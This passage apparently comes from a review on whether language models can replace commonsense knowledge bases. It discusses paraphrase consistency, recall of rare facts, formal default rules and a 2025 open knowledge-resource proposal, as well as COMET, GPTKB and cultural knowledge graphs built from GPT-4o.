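One objection to using a language model as a knowledge base is that a knowledge base should return the same fact however the query is phrased. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that other templates gave better or worse results for some relations. They replied that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on the knowledge stored in a model, and that a knowledge base is just as strict, since a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing if the relation is called "works-For". The reply is partly fair, but a user can look up a relation's name in the schema, and there is no equivalent reference for the phrasing that will retrieve a particular fact from BERT.

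Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested how consistently models responded to 328 paraphrases of 38 relations. Consistency was poor in every model they tested, although it varied a lot between relations. They concluded that such models were not yet suitable for representing knowledge robustly.

Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded, but average accuracy hides this. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models. They turned off random sampling, so any change in an answer came from the wording. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% by majority verdict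 over all the wordings of each question. But the majority verdict differed from the original one on 13.9% of the questions, with gains and losses almost exactly cancelling out.

The study's largest figures need careful interpretation. Each answer was graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grade for Qwen3 1.7B changed on 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions, but the model got only about 1% of them right, so nearly all of the changes must have been between incorrect and not attempted. Human checkers also judged that 2% to 8% of the paraphrases, depending on the dataset, differed in meaning from the original. GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study, is well behind the best current ones.

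Having a model paraphrase the question before answering had small, mixed effects on accuracy. On a subset of SimpleQA, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 39.4% to 41.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 20.9% to 18.4%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose three points, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far less often.

The objection is therefore much weaker as a claim about average accuracy, but a language model still can't guarantee that rewording a question won't change the answer, and a user who gets one answer can't tell whether a different phrasing would have produced another. A knowledge base doesn't fully solve this problem. If a language model has to translate each question into a query, the wording can affect the translation. GPT-5.1's queries to Wikidata also answered only about a fifth of the CommonWhy questions.

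### Rare facts

The other standard objection is that models learn what people often write about and miss the rest. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this with 18,171 questions generated from DBpedia and from databases of films, books and academic publications. The models could answer "unsure". The researchers ranked the entities in each source by popularity. Head entities are the most popular and together account for a third of all the popularity, torso entities account for the next third, and the rest are tail entities. Popularity is so uneven that 99.9% of films are in the tail.

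| GPT-4's answers | Head | Torso | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 | 30.9 |
| Wrong (%) | 23.3 | 19.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |

When asked who wrote the 1996 book *Choke*, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk instead of Stuart Woods. Palahniuk wrote a better-known book with the same title. Size alone didn't prevent such errors, since the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA did no better than the 33-billion version.

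Sun and colleagues also asked whether language models would replace knowledge graphs. They proposed keeping popular facts both as triples and in a model's weights, and suggested that triples might be the best form for rare and recent facts. They guessed that models already capture type relations well, such as which things are kinds of dog. If so, it may no longer be worth building very deep type hierarchies by hand, which would affect the IsA part of a graph like ConceptNet most.

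GPT-4 is now old, and newer results change the diagnosis. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes storing a fact from recalling it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. A model has stored, or encoded, a fact if it can reproduce the fact when given the Wikipedia text that precedes it. It knows the fact only if it can also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. For example, it should be able to say where Oasis played its first gig and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. In each case, more than half of the model's gradable answers had to be right.

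GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. The table shows how recall depends on a fact's popularity for Gemini 3 Pro. Rare facts come from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and popular ones from the most-viewed fifth.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts (%) | Rare facts (%) |
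|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6 | 63.3 |

Reasoning raised recall of popular facts by 11.3 points and of rare facts by 20.1, which narrowed the gap to 12.5 points. Calderon and colleagues also compared wording close to Wikipedia's with more natural wording and found no significant effect in 104 tests. This fits with the results of Faghih and colleagues, because the tests compared overall performance and would not detect individual answers that changed in opposite directions.

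This study shows that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model hasn't encoded the fact, which also helps to explain why generated-knowledge prompting works. It doesn't show that models have encoded nearly everything, because its rare facts all have a Wikipedia page, and most of the films in the tail of *Head-to-Tail* are probably much more obscure.

For common sense, the objection about rare facts is weaker still, because commonsense facts concern popular subjects almost by definition, even if people seldom state them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly agree on the standard answers to common factual questions, and turns to rare facts as a harder test. A knowledge base can still improve accuracy when a commonsense question involves an obscure person or place, as in CoLoTa, but it then contributes facts about that person or place rather than the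 common sense.

### Triples, context and exceptions

Yejin Choi, who helped build ATOMIC, questions the form of the older knowledge bases. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (2022), she argues that intuitive reasoning depends on language and that formal logic has fundamental limitations for modeling it. According to *Yejin Choi*, the MacArthur Foundation's profile from the year she received its fellowship, she considers even conditional probabilities too rigid for the complexity of common sense.

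The argument against a formal knowledge base is that nearly every commonsense statement is true only in some contexts, and nobody can list all the contexts and exceptions in advance, as with the birds that can't fly. If both premises hold, a formal knowledge base will always be incomplete or wrong somewhere, and ordinary language is a better medium because it leaves the exceptions to the reader. This argument is mainly about accuracy and coverage, and isn't an objection to explicit knowledge itself. Choi (2023) argues in the keynote abstract *Common Sense* that smaller models can still have an edge over much larger ones if they have knowledge or better reasoning algorithms to draw on.

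People who build formal knowledge bases accept much of this about triples. Chaudhri and colleagues, whose 2025 paper came out of a workshop on the subject, call triples "awkward, or insufficiently expressive" for general knowledge. They give the example of a drug that increases a gene's activity in one context and reduces it in another. Their remedy is a richer formal language. One candidate is answer set programming, which expresses default rules like Cyc's by letting a rule depend on the absence of a proof:

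- flies(x) if bird(x) and not exception(x)
- exception(x) if penguin(x)

Here "not exception(x)" means that the program can't derive that x is an exception. From bird(Tweety) alone, it concludes that Tweety flies. If someone adds penguin(Tweety), it withdraws the conclusion, and no contradiction arises. This solves the logical problem, since one rule can have any number of exceptions and people can add them later, but in practice the program will still conclude that Tweety flies if Tweety has a broken wing and nobody has recorded it. Chaudhri and colleagues also admit that current formal theories have no good way to separate senses of a word, as in "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol".

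Neuhaus and Hastings, in *The illusionary goal of automating ontology development*, defend formal knowledge on other grounds. They argue that building an ontology, a formal definition of the concepts in a field and how they relate, consists largely of getting people to agree. In their view, the developers have to reach a consensus with each other and with the wider community that will use the ontology, which requires people to take part, so nobody can fully automate the work, with or without language models. The need for agreement is a good reason for hospitals, for instance, to maintain shared definitions of diseases, but a weaker reason to write down common sense, because people mostly agree on it already and rarely need shared definitions of everyday objects such as fridges.

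Facts stored as plain language are harder to maintain. Ilievski and colleagues surveyed 20 sources of commonsense knowledge and found little overlap between them, even after merging the relations into 13 broad types. They argue that facts stored as loose text are hard to combine, and that unless they are combined, nobody can measure what the sources cover or leave out. They also suspect that text alone may fall short of human reasoning about context, which Choi expects language to provide. Neither claim has been tested directly. Benchmark results favour language. Chaudhri and colleagues concede that programs now do well on the Winograd schema challenge, which tests common sense in resolving pronouns, without the explicit knowledge the test was meant to require.

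### Inspecting and correcting what a system relies on

Lenat and Marcus write that language models learn to produce plausible text, which is not always correct. They argue that if people instead supply curated facts and rules of thumb, and a program deduces what follows, users can see the whole line of reasoning behind every answer and trace each fact to its source. They list 16 properties that a trustworthy system should have and conclude that it will need to combine a language model with a formal reasoner.

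Even if a model answers 99% of benchmark questions correctly, its users don't know which of its answers are wrong. An explicit knowledge base lets a system give a proof for each answer it derives, but a proof is only as reliable as the stored facts, and few outsiders can examine the facts in Cyc.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* largely shares the position of Lenat and Marcus and repeats their claim that language models don't reason and only match patterns. That claim looks weaker now that newer models gain so much from reasoning before they answer, but the argument for guarantees doesn't depend on it. A model can now write its reasoning in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. Someone still has to make sure the premises about the world are true, such as the size of a fridge, and a curated knowledge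 base is one place to keep them.

Correcting a triple is easier and safer than training the correction into a model's weights. But developers can now also put the corrected fact in the prompt. The fact can come from an ordinary document with a named source, and people can inspect and correct documents too. The knowledge base's remaining advantage over documents is that its formal statements allow a program to prove that an answer follows from them.

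### The 2025 proposal for a new knowledge resource

Chaudhri and colleagues wrote their paper after more than 50 researchers met at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They define a knowledge resource as curated knowledge that people can examine and verify. Such a resource could contain rules, causal models or even unambiguous natural language, so the proposal is broader than a new ConceptNet.

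In their view, the missing piece is a verifiable, general-purpose source that anyone can use. Commercial knowledge graphs cover people, places and organisations but avoid everyday common sense. Language models have a great deal of knowledge, but it is implicit and comes without formal guarantees. Cyc is mostly closed. The paper names several groups who would benefit:

- Engineers who build robots need knowledge about everyday tasks and currently write it afresh for each project.
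- Fact-checkers need trusted knowledge to detect false claims and now rely heavily on human experts.
- Software developers could install a module of knowledge as easily as a Python library.
- Machine learning researchers would get training data that goes beyond simple facts.
- Scientists in fields such as biomedicine, where nobody can read everything, could combine findings and check whether they are consistent.

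The resource would be modeled on Hugging Face, the public repository where developers download neural networks. Contributors would upload modules of knowledge, each with its sources and the contexts in which it applies. The site would arrange modules by the tasks they help with and let visitors try out reasoning programs without installing anything. To avoid Cyc's fate, everything would be open source. A nonprofit foundation, possibly starting as a virtual institute, would run the resource. Language models would help by suggesting knowledge, interviewing experts and translating text into formal statements, and people would check the results.

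The case for the proposal depends far more on guarantees and maintenance than on accuracy. Its strongest examples are cases where the rules are known and errors are costly, such as income tax. One of its accuracy examples, that people easily beat chatbots at basic arithmetic, comes from a 2023 study of ChatGPT and is weak evidence about current models. Chaudhri and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs have made great progress on many of the tasks Lenat originally intended for Cyc, including translation and speech understanding. In 1995, Lenat asked how far users would get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense. Chaudhri and colleagues consider the question still open, though for those tasks the answer seems to be quite far.

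Staffing is a serious obstacle. Chaudhri and colleagues report falling numbers of academic posts, researchers and students in knowledge representation, the study of how to write knowledge down formally. There is also no plan to replace its teachers when they retire. A paid staff spent well over 1,000 person-years building Cyc. An open project would depend on volunteers with skills that fewer universities now teach, and language models would have to make up much of the difference. Chaudhri and colleagues write that much work remains before their vision becomes a research programme.

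### The knowledge base as training data

A knowledge base can also be useful without anyone consulting it when a question arrives. *COMET* (2019) shows how to fine-tune a language model on triples from ATOMIC or ConceptNet. The model's input is a head and a relation, and it learns to write the tail. Training minimises

L = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the head, relation and tail in order, and the sum covers only the tokens of the tail. A low value means that the model considers the correct tail likely. After training, the model can write tails for events that ATOMIC doesn't contain, so a new sentence no longer has to match an existing node.

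Human judges accepted up to 77.5% of the model's top outputs for ATOMIC relations and 91.7% for ConceptNet relations. The ATOMIC figure is fairly close to the 86.2% of the graph's own entries that workers accepted.

*COMET-ATOMIC 2020* (2020) argues that people will never write a graph that covers every situation, so the best measure of a graph is how well a model trained on it handles new ones. ATOMIC 2020, a graph designed for that purpose, has 1.33 million triples with 23 relations about social interactions, physical objects and events, and concentrates on knowledge that pretrained models lacked. In a human evaluation, a version of the language model BART trained on this graph was about 12 points more accurate than GPT-3 given a few worked examples, although GPT-3 had more than 430 times as many parameters.

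This is strong evidence that explicit knowledge could replace scale as a way to improve accuracy in 2020, and it fits Choi's later point about smaller models. However, the trained model loses the graph's guarantees, because it can write a false tail as fluently as a true one, and correcting a triple has no effect until someone retrains the model. GPT-3 is also a much weaker baseline than today's models, which supply knowledge that researchers turn into graphs.

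### The knowledge base as a model's output

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes a method called GPTKB, which works roughly as follows:

1. It starts with one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and asks the model for triples about him.
2. The model picks out the named entities among the tails.
3. Each of these becomes the head of a new request, and the process repeats.
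4. A later stage consolidates the results.

A GPT-4o mini run that stopped after ten rounds produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours for $3,500. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 on 100 million triples from GPT-4.1 for *GPTKB v1.5*. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) presents a smaller graph of 38.4 million triples that separates entities with the same name.

These graphs let people browse and query a model's knowledge, but they don't make it correct. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool for building such graphs from any model, includes false beliefs on purpose because it is meant for inspection, and it leaves validation to outside evidence. Checking would take most of the effort. At ten seconds per triple, a person would need about 278,000 hours, or 139 working years, to check 100 million triples. A sample takes much less time to check, but it only gives an estimate of the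 error rate and doesn't identify errors outside the sample.

GPTKB collects facts about named entities. Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, did something similar for everyday customs, one of the few kinds of common sense that people don't all share. They asked GPT-4o for if-then statements about 65 subjects, such as breakfast and weddings, in China, Indonesia, Japan, England and Egypt. The format resembles ATOMIC's, with relations for what a person needs, does next or causes. They then asked GPT-4o for the steps in between and for what would follow, over three rounds, and joined the statements into paths. This produced 37,363 statements in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages.

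Two native speakers per country judged the quality of the statements. For the four countries where English is not the native language, they rated 81% to 89% of the English statements correct, against 71% to 85% of those in the local language. For Egypt, they considered 57% of the English statements specific to the culture but only 13% of the Arabic ones. GPT-4o seems to express this knowledge better in English, even for countries with a different native language.

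Tonga and colleagues then added statements or paths to the prompts of 12 small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters). They tested the models on two benchmarks with three options per question. IndoCulture covers 11 Indonesian provinces, and ArabCulture covers 13 Arab countries. The table shows the average change in accuracy with English prompts, in percentage points. Mango is an earlier collection of cultural facts from language models.

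| Added to the prompt | IndoCulture | ArabCulture |
|---|---|---|
| Mango facts | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| English statements | +0.8 | −0.7 |
| English paths | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Indonesian or Arabic statements | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Indonesian or Arabic paths | +1.2 | −1.2 |

The averages on ArabCulture hide big differences between models. Arabic statements raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 49.3% to 59.6% but lowered the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 57.3% to 42.9%. Half of the models scored within two points of guessing before they received any facts. The graph also matches this benchmark poorly, since it covers only Egypt among the benchmark's 13 countries. It matches IndoCulture better, but the gains there were still only about a point.

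The graph helped more with story writing. Three of the models wrote short stories set in China, Indonesia and Egypt, and two annotators per country rated them from 1 to 10. Paths from the graph raised the cultural relevance score for every model and country, in one case from 6.3 to 8.7. Story writing is a more natural use for a path, which already contains a sequence of events. It is also an easier test, because a story that includes the customs from its prompt will look more relevant even if the model has learned nothing about the culture.

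A graph that GPT-4o wrote passes on some of what GPT-4o learned to smaller models, along with its mistakes. Tonga and colleagues warn that it may also pass on stereotypes and advise against using it in products without careful thought. They didn't test models of GPT-4o's size. The graph can't give GPT-4o facts it never had, though it might help GPT-4o recall some. New knowledge about a culture would have to come from the people who live in it, and they would also have to update the graph as customs change.
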